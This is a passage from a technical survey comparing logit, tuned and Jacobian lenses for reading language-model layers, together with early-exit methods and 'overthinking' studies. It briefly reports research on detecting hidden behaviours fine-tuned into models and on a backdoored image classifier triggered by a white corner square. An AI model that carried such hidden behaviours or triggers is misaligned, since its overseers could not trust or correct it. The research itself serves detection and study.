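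Computing the matrices takes one forward pass and d backward passes per prompt, where d is the length of the state (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, 2026). For the largest GPT-2, that would be 1,600 backward passes per prompt, but the matrices need computing only once per model. Few prompts may be enough. Gurnee and colleagues report that with just ten prompts, the lens did better than the other two lenses on their tests. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) fits a lens of this kind to the open model Qwen3-VL-8B and finds that the pattern of similarities between layers was almost the same with 100 prompts as with 1,000. This means the average settles quickly, but not that it is a good readout.

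### The three lenses on unspoken steps

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, and gave each layer's depth as a percentage. On one prompt with the answer "red", the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below 58% depth it gave fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% depth onwards.

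A larger comparison used six kinds of prompt, including multi-step factual questions, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. Each prompt had a known intermediate concept that the model should need but that appears in neither the prompt nor the output. Each lens was scored by how high it ranked that concept at any layer.

The Jacobian lens came first on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was small on multi-step questions and word associations and large on the other four. The tuned lens came last, and it recovered almost nothing on associations and rhymes. In those two tests, the next token at the tested positions was a full stop or a line break, so predicting it correctly did not reveal the concept.

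Each lens assigns every word a direction in the residual stream, and the researchers next tested whether the model uses these directions. On multi-step questions, they removed the direction for the intermediate concept. Removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing either of the other lenses' directions. They also swapped concepts by exchanging the state's components along two directions. Swapping "spider" and "ant", for example, changed the model's answer from "8" to "6". Over 50 multi-step questions, such swaps produced the intended new answer in 70% of cases for both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

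The researchers also swapped the answers' own directions at different depths, because the "spider" direction could already contain some of "8", and swapping it would then simply replace the answer. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answer, which is consistent with the model first working out the animal and then how many legs it has.

Barez and colleagues write that the logit and tuned lenses are largely not useful for interventions. That seems too strong, since removing the directions these lenses find still had about half the effect on multi-step questions.

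The order reverses when the measure is agreement with the model's next-token distribution. The tuned lens was the best at every depth and the Jacobian lens was the worst, with even the logit lens closer to the output through most of the network. Neither lens is best on both measures. Gurnee and colleagues chose concepts that are missing from the output, and a lens trained to match the output should do badly on those. The tuned lens is a good choice for finding how early the final answer becomes predictable. But if it shows "Canberra" at an early layer where the Jacobian lens shows only "Australia", the safer interpretation is that the state contains enough information to predict the answer, but not the answer itself.

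In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's success at predicting the model's output is weak evidence about what the states contain. The lens's matrix there was close to the identity, and removing its learned constant made its readings almost the same as the logit lens's. Its advantage over the logit lens therefore came from the constant, which is the same for every prompt, like adding (0,3) in the toy model. This may not hold for all models, because *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* checked the tuned lens for such biases and concluded that its early readings do reflect what the states contain.

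### What the Jacobian lens misses

The Jacobian lens has one direction per token, so it can only identify concepts that have a single-token name. "Prompt injection", for example, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to realise they belong together. The lens also doesn't show how concepts relate. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" could mean that the spider has eight legs or that there are eight spiders. Some readings make no sense to the researchers even in the layers where the lens works well.

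In Sonnet 4.5 those layers run from about 38% to 92% of the depth. Earlier readings are mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues can't say whether early states contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read it. In the last layers the readings turn into next-token predictions. In one experiment they told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly". Partway through the word "crookedly", the Jacobian lens showed "orange" in a range of middle layers, but in the final layers it showed only the rest of the word, "edly". All three lenses converge in the final layers because little computation remains between the state and the output.

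The Jacobian lens also describes much of the model's state poorly, since a combination of the few most active word directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. Suppressing the strongest of these directions left performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions almost unchanged, so some of the rest of the state matters for facts. A fact that doesn't appear in the lens may therefore still be available to the model.

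### When an average derivative makes a good readout

A derivative describes small changes, but the lens multiplies the whole state by it. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, published an analysis in August of when this is justified. Let y be the average of the final states at the current and later positions. The best linear readout of y from a state h is the one with the smallest average squared error, and ordinary regression gives it:

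y ≈ W · h + b, with W = Cov(y, h) · Cov(h)⁻¹ and b = E[y] − W · E[h]

If the states follow a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian equals W, by Stein's lemma.

The function f(h) = h³, whose derivative is 3h², shows why the distribution matters. If h follows the standard Gaussian distribution, the average derivative and the slope of the regression line are both 3. If h is instead −1 or 1 with equal probability, the average derivative is still 3, but the regression line passes through (−1, −1) and (1, 1), so its slope is 1.

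Even with Gaussian states, the Jacobian lens matches only W and leaves out b, the missing constant from the toy model. A linear readout also can't follow a curve, whatever W and b are. Yan and colleagues estimated the errors from curvature and from non-Gaussian states in the open model Qwen3-8B, and found that both were larger in layers further from the output. They suggest that this explains the noisy early readings, and describe their work as still in progress.

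Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that real states are far from Gaussian, because a few of their entries are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. They add that an average of Jacobians may not resemble any of the individual Jacobians. Suppose the later layers rotate a two-entry state 90 degrees to the left on half of all prompts and 90 degrees to the right on the other half. Each rotation preserves all the information in the state, but the two average to a matrix of zeros, so the lens recovers nothing.

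They argue that the average favours directions that have a large effect on the output, as long as that effect changes little from one token position to the next and is similar across contexts. The topic of a document could be such a direction, but a word's grammatical type could not, because it changes from word to word. They confirmed that the lens behaves this way on an artificial prediction task, for both a mathematically optimal predictor and a small transformer. If the same holds in large models, the lens will tend to miss information whose effect depends heavily on context, even when the model uses that information.

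The objection weakens the claim that the Jacobian lens is close to the best linear readout, but it fits the rest of Yan and colleagues' analysis fairly well. Their formula includes a term for the error from non-Gaussian states, and in their measurements this error appears to be largest in the early layers, where the lens is known to work badly.

Both analyses also imply that a plain average over all positions might not be the best choice. When Yan and colleagues kept only the 20% of position pairs with the strongest effects, the number of layer and position combinations where the intermediate concept reached the lens's top ten rose from 18.7 to 22.1, averaged over the six kinds of prompt. There was no gain on multi-step questions.

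The J++-lens, a refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, sorts the states at each layer into eight clusters and averages the Jacobian separately for each. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, it then combines the eight averages with weights that make the lens good at finding known intermediate steps, such as "heart" in a question about how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. Distillation was meant to avoid this reliance on labelled answers, which makes a lens's success on similar questions weaker evidence about the model.

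Petrowitsch and colleagues tested these lenses on models they had fine-tuned to have hidden behaviours. They used each lens to decode the directions of the weight changes and checked how high it ranked a word that names the behaviour. At the median layer, the Jacobian lens did better than the logit lens in 10 of 12 settings. It rarely did better when all the layers were combined, because it ranked the same unrelated words highly in many of them. The J++-lens did better than the logit lens in all 12 settings. These results concern weight changes rather than the states of a running model, but they suggest that the Jacobian lens, too, is biased towards certain words.

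| Lens | What it is fitted to | Question it answers | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | What would the model output if the later layers added nothing? | Misreads states that use another format or lack a constant that later layers add |
| Tuned lens | The model's final output distribution | Which output does this state predict? | Shows an answer that the model has not yet worked out |
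| Jacobian lens | The average effect of small changes in the state on present and later final states | Which words does this state dispose the model to say, now or later? | Misses concepts that have no single token or whose effect varies with context, and gives noise in early layers |

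## How early the final answer settles, and what early exit shows

A lens gives a prediction after every layer, so researchers can look for the layer from which it agrees with the model's output. If "Canberra" leads from layer 15 onwards on the Australia prompt, the answer has settled by layer 15 on one measure of agreement, but other measures can give very different layers for the same prompt. Early exit is a more practical test, because it stops the model at an intermediate layer and uses the prediction there as the answer, so any loss of quality appears in the model's text.

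### Five measures on one prompt

A layer has a top-1 match when its top word is also the top word of the final output. Each layer's match rate is the share of prompts on which this happens, and its flip rate is the remaining share. The rank of the final answer is the position of the model's final top word in the layer's list. KL divergence measures how much the layer's whole probability distribution differs from the final one. Prediction depth, which Belrose and colleagues adapted from research on image classifiers, is the number of layers after which the top word stops changing.

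Suppose a model has eight layers and a vocabulary of four words, and a lens gives these predictions for "The capital of Australia is":

| Layer | "Canberra" | "Sydney" | "Perth" | "the" | Rank of "Canberra" | KL of output from layer (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 10% | 6% | 80% | 4 | 2.41 |
| 2 | 15% | 20% | 5% | 60% | 3 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 40% | 15% | 10% | 35% | 1 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 60% | 25% | 5% | 10% | 1 | 0.09 |
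| 5 | 40% | 50% | 5% | 5% | 2 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 42% | 48% | 5% | 5% | 2 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 80% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 1 | 0.46 |
| 8 (output) | 50% | 40% | 5% | 5% | 1 | 0 |

"Canberra" first leads after layer 3, loses the lead to "Sydney" for two layers, and regains it after layer 7. The first top-1 match is therefore at layer 3, but the prediction depth is 7.

Yet another layer, layer 6, is closest to the output by KL divergence, at 0.02 bits, although its top word is wrong. Layer 7 has the right top word, but its divergence is more than twenty times as large because it gives "Sydney" only 10%, while the final output gives it 40%.

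Measuring the flip rate only at layer 4 would miss the reversal. The top word at that layer is the same as the final one, so this prompt doesn't count as a flip, even though the top word changes twice afterwards. A low flip rate at one layer doesn't mean that the answer stays the same through the later layers.

### The same state can settle at different layers

All five measures also depend on the lens. *Lexical Reference Frames* (2026) compares three readouts of the same computation in OLMo3-7B, an open model with 32 layers, at one position and every fourth layer. A new readout, which uses fitted estimates of typical attention outputs, gives the model's final token from layer 16 on. The Jacobian lens gives it from layer 20 and the logit lens from layer 24.

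With the logit lens, intermediate layers may not agree with the model's final answer until very late. Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Level Control of Language Model Execution in Agent Frameworks*, applied the lens to Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, on 5,000 yes/no, multiple-choice and counting questions. The lens's top token matched the model's on 0.18% of the questions after layer 23, 32% after layer 32 and 78% after layer 35, one layer before the end. The test is strict because it considers every token in the vocabulary. A layer that already favoured "yes" over "no" would still fail if an unrelated token ranked above both.

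Much of the delay may come from the readout. Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, measured how often different readouts of layer 12 in a small 24-layer Qwen model gave an acceptable next token, meaning one of the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the full model's probability. The logit lens did so at most 1.4% of the time. A readout that applies a fitted matrix and constant, as the tuned lens does, did so 61% to 78% of the time, depending on the kind of text.

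Adding a small neural network to the fitted map raised acceptance only from 63.8% to 64.5%. Kaplan concludes that the readout is limited by the information available at that depth, not by the readout's form. But the larger readout reached 95.4% accuracy on its training examples, so it had largely memorised them. The test doesn't rule out that it would have extracted more information from the states with more training data.

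### What the first layers seem to guess

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, published in October 2025 and revised in March 2026, tracks the tuned lens's predictions across the layers of the largest GPT-2, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. The researchers gave each model Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and grouped the lens's top tokens by how often they occur in Wikipedia.

In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions after the first layer, but only about a third of the final predictions. When the first-layer guess was one of these ten tokens, the final prediction was different about 80% of the time. When the guess was outside the hundred most frequent tokens, it changed close to 100% of the time. The researchers call this pattern "guess-then-refine", because early layers predict common words when they have little context, and later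 layers replace them with words that fit.

An unbiased forecast would also produce a gap like the one between 75% and a third, so the gap does not by itself show a bias towards common words. Suppose the state contains nothing useful, and "the" is the most common next token, at 5%. The best forecast then gives "the" 5% on every prompt, which makes it the top token every time. Counting only top tokens hides how uncertain the forecast is. The researchers also compared average probabilities, and found that the tuned lens gave frequent tokens about as much probability in early layers as the model did in its output.

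They also retrained the lens after cutting the weight of "the" in its training loss to a thousandth. "The" was still the second most common top token in early layers, which they take as evidence that the pattern comes from the states and not from the lens's training. The check is useful, but it doesn't rule out the lens's training as the cause, because the other frequent tokens kept their full weight. If the unembedding gives frequent tokens similar directions, a constant in the lens that raises the others would also raise "the". This is possible because the tuned lens's advantage in the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 came from its constant. An early "the" may therefore show only that the state contains little information about the next word, not that the model first predicts "the" and later changes its prediction.

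The same problem affects a finding about parts of speech. When the model's final word was a determiner such as "the", that word first became the top prediction at around layer 5 in Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, compared with close to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. But a lens that outputs "the" whenever it has no information about the next word will match the final answer at layer 1 each time that answer is "the". Some determiners therefore seem to settle early only because they were the lens's default output.

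### Collecting the options, then choosing

In multiple-choice questions, working out which answers are allowed is separate from choosing one. The same researchers tested the four models on four such tasks, including MMLU (a knowledge test with options A to D) and a task with the labels "positive" and "negative". Each prompt began with four worked examples.

The tuned lens showed the valid options rising to the top ranks in the first half of the layers, then changing order in later layers. On MMLU, Pythia-6.9B's leading option kept changing and tended to be A in the middle layers. On the sentiment task, "positive" led on average until the last layer. Decoding a middle layer on that task would therefore often give "positive" regardless of the text, which reflects the model's default more than its judgement.

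Activation patching supports the division into two phases without relying on the lens. The researchers took the state at the answer position from a sentiment prompt and copied it into an MMLU run at the same layer. The model still answered with A, B, C or D when they did this in early layers, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in later layers. By then, the state determined which set of answers the model would use.

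In three of the models, this switch came close to the layer where the tuned lens first showed only valid options among the top-ranked tokens. In Llama3-8B, the lens estimate was too late because it relied on exact token matches, and the model had already narrowed down the type of answer. On the sentiment task, "neutral", which was not an option, stayed near the top, and on MMLU a lowercase letter sometimes replaced an option.

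The patching experiment shows when the model settles on a set of answers, but it does not test when the model selects one of them. Testing that would require copying states between two MMLU questions with different answers.

### Facts that take several tokens

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* tests factual recall with prompts such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in", whose answer, "New York City", is three tokens long. For each token of the answer, the researchers recorded the earliest layer at which the tuned lens ranked it first.

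Single-token answers became the top prediction at around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama3-8B, both of which have 32 layers. The first token of a longer answer took until about layer 25 in both models. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the first token became the top prediction at around layer 27, the second at 20 and the third at 12.

Predicting the later tokens of an answer doesn't require the same knowledge as predicting the first. Once "New York" is in the text, "City" is an easy continuation, even for a model that hasn't learned where the statue stands. The model has to pick the answer at the first token, so averaging over the whole answer makes the fact appear to settle earlier than it does. The first match could also be temporary, as at layer 3 in the table above, but the researchers found similar patterns when they recorded the last time a token entered the top ranks.

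To check these results, they measured how often each layer's top token matched the final one. Early layers matched much more often for later tokens of an answer than for earlier ones. The researchers call this an early-exit experiment, but it uses the same lens on the same kind of prompts, and they didn't let the model continue writing from an early answer. The experiment confirms the pattern with a second measure, but it doesn't test the lens.

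The main analysis of facts includes only prompts that the model answered correctly. The researchers excluded wrong answers because they have no known length and may not be attempts to state the fact. But if every final answer is right, any intermediate answer that differs from it is wrong or incomplete, so the later layers always appear to improve the answer. The data can't include a case in which "Canberra" was the top answer at an intermediate layer and the model then output "Sydney".

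A separate analysis used another language model to select wrong answers that were still attempts to state a fact. In these answers, later tokens again tended to settle sooner than first tokens, but multi-token answers did not take more layers than single-token answers, as they had when correct. The layer numbers for correct answers therefore may not apply to wrong ones.

### Whether harder predictions use more layers

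If easy answers settle early, prediction depth might measure how hard a question is for the model. Belrose and colleagues compared it with another measure of difficulty, the point in training when the model's answer to a question stopped changing. They used 143 versions of Pythia 12B saved during training and computed prediction depth on the last one.

On all 11 multiple-choice tasks with reported results, the model's answers tended to settle at a deeper layer for questions it had learned later in training. With the tuned lens, the rank correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.66, and most were around 0.5. The logit lens gave weaker correlations on eight of the tasks, including negative ones on two. Prediction depth therefore seems to measure something real about the model if the lens is good enough.

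How early an answer settles doesn't measure whether the model knows it, since wrong answers can also settle early or late. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, the correlation was 0.50 even though the model answered only 21.4% of the questions correctly.

Concluding that harder questions make the model use more of its layers requires further evidence. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for direct evidence by skipping one layer at a time, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B. Skipping a layer in the first half changed what many later layers added, while skipping one in the second half changed this much less. Skipping a second-half layer also had almost no effect on the processing of later tokens, though it still affected the current prediction. About halfway through the model, the logit lens began to approach the output, as measured by KL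 divergence and overlap with the model's top five tokens. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the current prediction.

They summarised the layers' influence in a depth score:

d = sum over layers l of l · e(l) / sum over layers l of e(l)

where e(l) is the effect of skipping layer l on the processing of later tokens. If harder problems relied on deeper layers, d should rise with difficulty. It stayed flat, both for mathematics problems of increasing difficulty and for questions that chain together more facts, with 20 examples at each level.

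*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* describes its results as "complexity-driven depth use", which sounds like the opposite finding, but both can be right because they measure different things. The layer at which a word becomes readable can vary with difficulty even if the model uses the same layers for every word. For example, in a model that runs the same 32 layers of computation for every token, "of" may be readable after layer 5 and "Canberra" only after layer 25. The depth score also counts only effects on later tokens, so it would miss extra work in late layers that affects only the current word.

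Calling the second half of the layers "refinement" can also understate its importance. In the eight-layer example, layers 5 to 8 shift the probabilities by only a few bits, but that shift determines whether the model names Canberra or Sydney.

### Stopping early on purpose

Early exit avoids some disputes about interpretation because the intermediate prediction becomes the output, which anyone can score. It tests whether an early state is good enough to answer from, but it can't show whether the full model would have used that answer, because the later layers don't run.

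The main difficulty is deciding when to stop without knowing what the full model would have said. Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, proposed a system called CALM that computes a confidence score after each layer and exits once the score reaches a threshold. They tried three scores:

- the gap between the two highest probabilities in the intermediate prediction
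- the cosine similarity between the current state and the state one layer earlier, on the idea that a state that has stopped moving has finished its work
- the output of a small linear classifier trained to predict whether the layer's top word agrees with the final one

Confidence alone is a poor guide to when the model can stop early. In the eight-layer example, the gap is 70 percentage points after layer 1, where "the" leads, and again after layer 7. Any threshold up to 0.7 therefore stops the model at layer 1 with the answer "the". The gap never reaches a higher threshold, so all eight layers run. Similarity between neighbouring states can be worse. In Kaplan's small Qwen model, it had almost no correlation with whether the early token was acceptable, while scores based on the predicted probabilities worked fairly well.

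CALM therefore chooses its threshold with a statistical test on a set of calibration prompts. The test gives a guarantee of the form

P( E[ D(Y_early, Y_full) ] ≤ δ ) ≥ 1 − ε

Here Y_early and Y_full are the texts the model writes with and without early exit, and D measures how much they differ, on a bounded scale. E is the average over new prompts of the same kind, and the outer probability P is over the choice of calibration prompts. With δ and ε both at 0.05, we can be 95% confident that the average difference is at most 0.05.

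The guarantee applies only to the average across prompts. If D is 1 when the two answers differ and 0 when they agree, the guarantee allows the answer to change on one prompt in 20, and those prompts could include every question about Australia. Because it compares the early answer with the full model's answer, it would also preserve the full model's mistakes. A second version instead limits the average loss of quality, measured against reference answers. It allows even more answers to change, as long as those that get worse are roughly balanced by others that get better.

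In CALM's experiments on summarising news articles, an exit rule that was given the full model's word in advance needed an average of 1.53 of 8 layers. The resulting summaries scored 38.24 on a measure of overlap with a reference, against 38.32 for the full model's. Two features of the set-up make this less surprising, so it may not show that models in general settle on the next word this early. The model has a separate encoder, which processes the whole article through all of its own layers before the 8 layers counted here write anything. Schuster and colleagues also trained all 8 of these layers to predict the next word, so the early layers had learned to give readable answers.

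### Training a model to answer early

In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens to read an ordinary Llama 7B, which has 32 layers, while it completed a short piece of code. A token needed 23.45 layers on average, so even a perfect exit rule that required no computation itself could have saved only about a quarter of the computation. The word "for" at the start of a loop took all 32 layers. The word "range" was the top prediction as early as layer 7, lost that position somewhere between layers 22 and 26, and then regained it, much like "Canberra" in the invented example. This is one prompt read with one lens, but it shows that the final answer can first appear more than 15 layers before it settles.

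LayerSkip changes training in two ways. The model skips layers at random, never the first and most often the last, so that it learns to depend less on the later ones. The training loss also scores predictions from intermediate layers, all decoded with the same unembedding. Scoring every layer at every step slowed training and made the last layer less accurate, so LayerSkip scores only some of the layers at a time.

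LayerSkip can also correct its early answers. The first few layers generate a draft of several tokens. The remaining layers then check the whole draft in one pass, keep the tokens before the first disagreement, and replace the token at that point. Because checking several tokens together is faster than generating them one by one, this sped up generation by a factor of 1.34 to 2.16, depending on the task. The share of draft tokens kept measures agreement between the early and final answers on text the model itself generates.

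*FlexEE* (2026) reports that when a model has been trained on every layer's predictions, its final token is often on a short list of an earlier layer's top-ranked candidates, though not necessarily ranked first. FlexEE keeps 30 candidates for Llama2 models and 80 for Llama3 models, and later exit layers choose only among those. If "Canberra" and "Sydney" are both on the list, the early layer has narrowed down the answer without settling it.

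### Early exit in ordinary models

Results from models trained to exit early don't show when an ordinary model's answers settle, because the training changes the intermediate states. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, tested models without such training. Their exit rule compares a layer's logits with the final logits, computed in advance, and stops when the two are similar enough. They set the threshold to skip as many layers as possible while losing at most five percentage points of accuracy.

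On MMLU, this rule skipped 4.69% of the layers in Llama2-7B, 0.18% in Llama3-8B and 0.10% in Qwen3-8B. Wei and colleagues conclude that newer models leave less room for early exit, but their figures are more mixed. The rule skipped 7.26% of the layers in gpt-oss-20b, an open model OpenAI released in 2025, and Qwen3-8B did much better than the older Qwen2-7B on their overall suitability score.

They present these results as an upper bound, but other exit rules could do better. Their rule requires the whole list of logits to be similar, even when the top word already matches, and it reads intermediate states without a fitted correction. Guan and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B, the top token after layer 33 of 36 already matched the output on 63% of questions. A rule that stopped there on only those questions would have skipped about 5% of all layers without changing the next token. The comparison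 is rough because the two studies used different questions, but it shows that a very low skip rate doesn't mean that nothing settles before the last layer.

Further training doesn't necessarily make a model's intermediate layers more like its output, which helps explain why those layers are hard to use. Wei and colleagues also found that the middle layers of Pythia-12B became less similar to the output as training went on. In Qwen3-4B, the instruction-tuned version came to resemble its output at a later layer than the base version did.

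### When average agreement hides a wrong answer

Suppose an intermediate layer matches the output on 940 of 950 ordinary tokens but only 25 of 50 tokens that state a fact. Its overall match rate is 96.5%, even though it predicts only half of the facts the model will state.

Kaplan found something similar in practice. He took ordinary, frozen models, fitted a readout at half depth, and let the model output a token early when the readout gave that token a high enough probability. Qwen2.5-7B solved all 60 of his arithmetic problems when run in full. With an exit threshold of 0.7, it produced 69% of its tokens early and solved 12. Yet 87.4% of the readout's tokens on arithmetic were acceptable to the full model, the highest rate among the seven kinds of text he tested.

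A typical solution was about 200 tokens long, and perhaps five of them contained the answer. If all five are wrong, the share of acceptable tokens falls by only 2.5 percentage points. The measure also accepts wrong tokens more easily there, because several digits may be plausible under the full model just before it writes one. Increasing the threshold to 0.85 raised the score to 34 out of 60. In the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same change raised it only from 10 to 11, so a more cautious rule doesn't reliably restore the answers.

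These scores don't measure how often the middle layer would have got the decisive digit wrong. Each token taken from the middle layer becomes part of the text the model reads next, so one odd word can spoil a solution long before the answer. In one case the model wrote "Miles: 1000", a number that appears nowhere in the problem, and then started repeating itself. When Kaplan made a smaller model take every token from its middle layer, the text stayed coherent for a median of about eight tokens. To isolate a single fact, researchers would have to give the model the same correct text up to the answer and compare the intermediate and final predictions only at that point.

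Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee the same answers either. Guan and colleagues built a system that chooses, after each layer from 23 on, whether to continue, exit, or pass the state through a trained map into the last layers of a smaller model. It got 166 of 231 test questions right, against 163 for the full Qwen3-8B, but its answers differed from the full model's on 20 of the 231. Nearly all the questions ended in the smaller model, so this is only partly a test of early exit. Still, it shows that similar overall accuracy isn't enough to support a claim about what the full model believes on a particular question.

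## Overthinking: when an intermediate layer is more accurate than the last

Stopping a model at an intermediate layer usually lowers its accuracy, but in a few experiments an intermediate layer gave the right answer more often than the last one did. Researchers call this overthinking. It might mean that the model encoded the right answer but still gave a false one. The best-known evidence for this interpretation comes from prompts that contain wrong examples.

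"Overthinking" also has a newer meaning in work on reasoning models, where it usually refers to written chains of thought that go on too long. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it this way. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) gives examples of models that write the correct answer and then reason on to a wrong one, and *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) studies the same kind of harm. The early answer in those cases is text that the model wrote and could read back, whereas a layer's early answer never appears in the text.

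### Image classifiers that pass over the right answer

The layer-by-layer sense of "overthinking" comes from *Shallow-Deep Networks* (Kaya, Hong and Dumitras, 2018), a study of networks that name the object in a picture. The researchers attached six small classifiers to each network, at points between 15% and 90% of its total computation. In their main case study, they trained only these classifiers and left the original network unchanged. Each network then makes seven predictions per picture, six internal and one final.

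By their definition, a network overthinks a picture if any internal classifier gets it right. Overthinking is wasteful if the final prediction is also right, because the remaining computation was unnecessary, and destructive if the final prediction is wrong. In a test with 200 classes, one network, VGG-16, classified 59% of the pictures correctly, but at least one of its seven predictions was right for 75%. Across all their networks and datasets, destructive overthinking accounted for up to half of the errors.

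These figures overstate what stopping early could gain, because someone would have to know which of the seven predictions to trust. On a yes/no task, seven random guesses include at least one right answer 99% of the time. Correct guesses are much rarer with 200 classes, but a network that switches between two similar classes still gets credit if any of its predictions was right. When Kaya and colleagues scored each internal classifier separately on this test, the best one in VGG-16 reached 59.3% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for the full network. In the other three unchanged networks, no internal classifier was more accurate than the final one.

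A network can overthink many pictures even if no intermediate layer is more accurate overall than the final layer. Studies of language models usually make the stronger claim that one fixed intermediate layer is more accurate on average.

Kaya and colleagues found a clear case of this stronger kind in a network with a backdoor, a hidden flaw that an attacker plants during training. The network worked normally on most pictures but answered "dog" whenever a small white square appeared in the corner. On pictures with the square, the fourth internal classifier was right 87% of the time, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38% and the final one only 12%. Stopping at the first sufficiently confident classifier raised the network's accuracy on these pictures to 84%. The fourth classifier may have done better only because the square had little effect on the network's state by that point, and the same explanation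 could apply to language models.

### False examples in a prompt

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) tested 11 language models on prompts with up to 40 solved examples, called demonstrations, followed by one unsolved case. In a sentiment task, each demonstration is a film review with the label "Positive" or "Negative". The researchers used correct labels in one condition and permuted them in another, so that every positive review had the label "Negative" and every negative review "Positive". The 14 datasets also covered hate speech, paraphrases, logical inference and news topics.

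With 40 demonstrations, permuted labels lowered the accuracy of GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, by 28 percentage points compared with correct labels. The model could have been making random errors or copying the pattern in the demonstrations. Tasks with more than two labels help distinguish these explanations, because random errors would be spread over all the wrong labels. GPT-J increasingly chose the wrong label assigned by the permutation, about twice as often after 40 demonstrations as at the start.

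The researchers then read every layer with the logit lens and scored each layer by calibrated accuracy. On a two-label task, a reading counts as correct if the right label gets more probability than that label's median across the dataset. Suppose the lens gives "Positive" 3% after positive reviews and 2% after negative ones, and gives "Negative" 2% after positive reviews and 3% after negative ones. The calibrated accuracy is 100%, even if the lens's top word is "the" every time.

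Calibration removes any constant preference for one label, which is useful because the logit lens has known biases. But a high calibrated score means only that the readout separates positive reviews from negative ones, and the correct label may not be the top answer. Without calibration, scores at early layers were much noisier and sometimes no better than chance, though GPT-J still showed overthinking on most datasets.

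In the early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and permuted labels. It then split at what Halawi and colleagues call the critical layer, which in GPT-J lay between layers 13 and 14 for all but two datasets. After that, accuracy kept improving with correct labels and fell with permuted ones. To measure the damage, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero, cutting GPT-J after layer 16, GPT2-XL after layer 30 and GPT-NeoX after layer 32:

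| Model | Permuted labels, full model | Permuted labels, late layers zeroed | Correct labels, full model | Correct labels, late layers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the 10-point gain in GPT-J is clear, the gain of less than 3 points in GPT2-XL is uncertain, and the 1-point gain in GPT-NeoX could easily be noise. GPT-J has by far the largest effect of the three models, and it is also the example the paper shows most often.

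The effect appeared in all 11 models. In each, one intermediate layer beat the last on at least 11 of 16 tasks (the 14 datasets and two toy tasks), and in Llama2-7B layer 19 did so on all 16. The winning layer differs from model to model. If the researchers chose it after seeing the results, some of these wins are luck, because the best of several dozen noisy scores will tend to beat any particular one, including the last layer's. The effect also depended on the prompt's wording. On one sentiment dataset, GPT-J's accuracy with permuted labels rose and then fell across the layers for 10 of 15 prompt formats. Four others didn't show the pattern, and the remaining one gave poor accuracy even with correct labels.

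Halawi and colleagues also write that models tend to overthink with correct demonstrations, and that removing late layers helps GPT2-XL. The averages in the table don't support this, since removing those layers lowered that model's accuracy with correct labels by half a point.

### The heads that copy false labels

To find out which part of the late layers lowers accuracy in GPT-J, the researchers zeroed the late attention heads and the late MLPs separately. Without the heads, accuracy on permuted labels was 47.6%, almost the same as with the late layers removed entirely. Without the MLPs, it was 38.0%, hardly better than the full model. Attention is the only part of a layer that can bring in information from the demonstrations, so this is what we'd expect if the model were copying labels from them. The pattern did not hold in GPT-NeoX, where removing the late heads slightly lowered accuracy.

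They then looked for individual heads that copy, which they call false induction heads. Induction heads, which earlier work had described, find a previous occurrence of the current token and promote whatever came after it. A false induction head would instead find earlier examples of the same class and promote their wrong labels. Its score is

score = (attention to labels of same-class examples) − (attention to labels of other examples) / (number of labels − 1)

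The researchers computed this score on a toy task of sorting objects into plants, sports and animals. Suppose the prompt labels every vegetable "sport" and ends with "beet". A head that puts 60% of its attention on the labels of the other vegetables and 10% on the labels of everything else scores 0.6 − 0.1/2 = 0.55. In all three models in the table, scores were low in early layers and rose around the critical layers.

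Zeroing the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and permuted labels, averaged over the 14 datasets. Accuracy with correct labels fell by only 1.3 points. Zeroing five random heads barely improved accuracy with permuted labels. The researchers chose the heads using only the toy task, so their effect on reviews and news articles is good evidence that they copy labels in general. On the toy task, the heads also raised the wrong label's score by 6.5 more than the right label's, while random sets of heads showed almost no difference.

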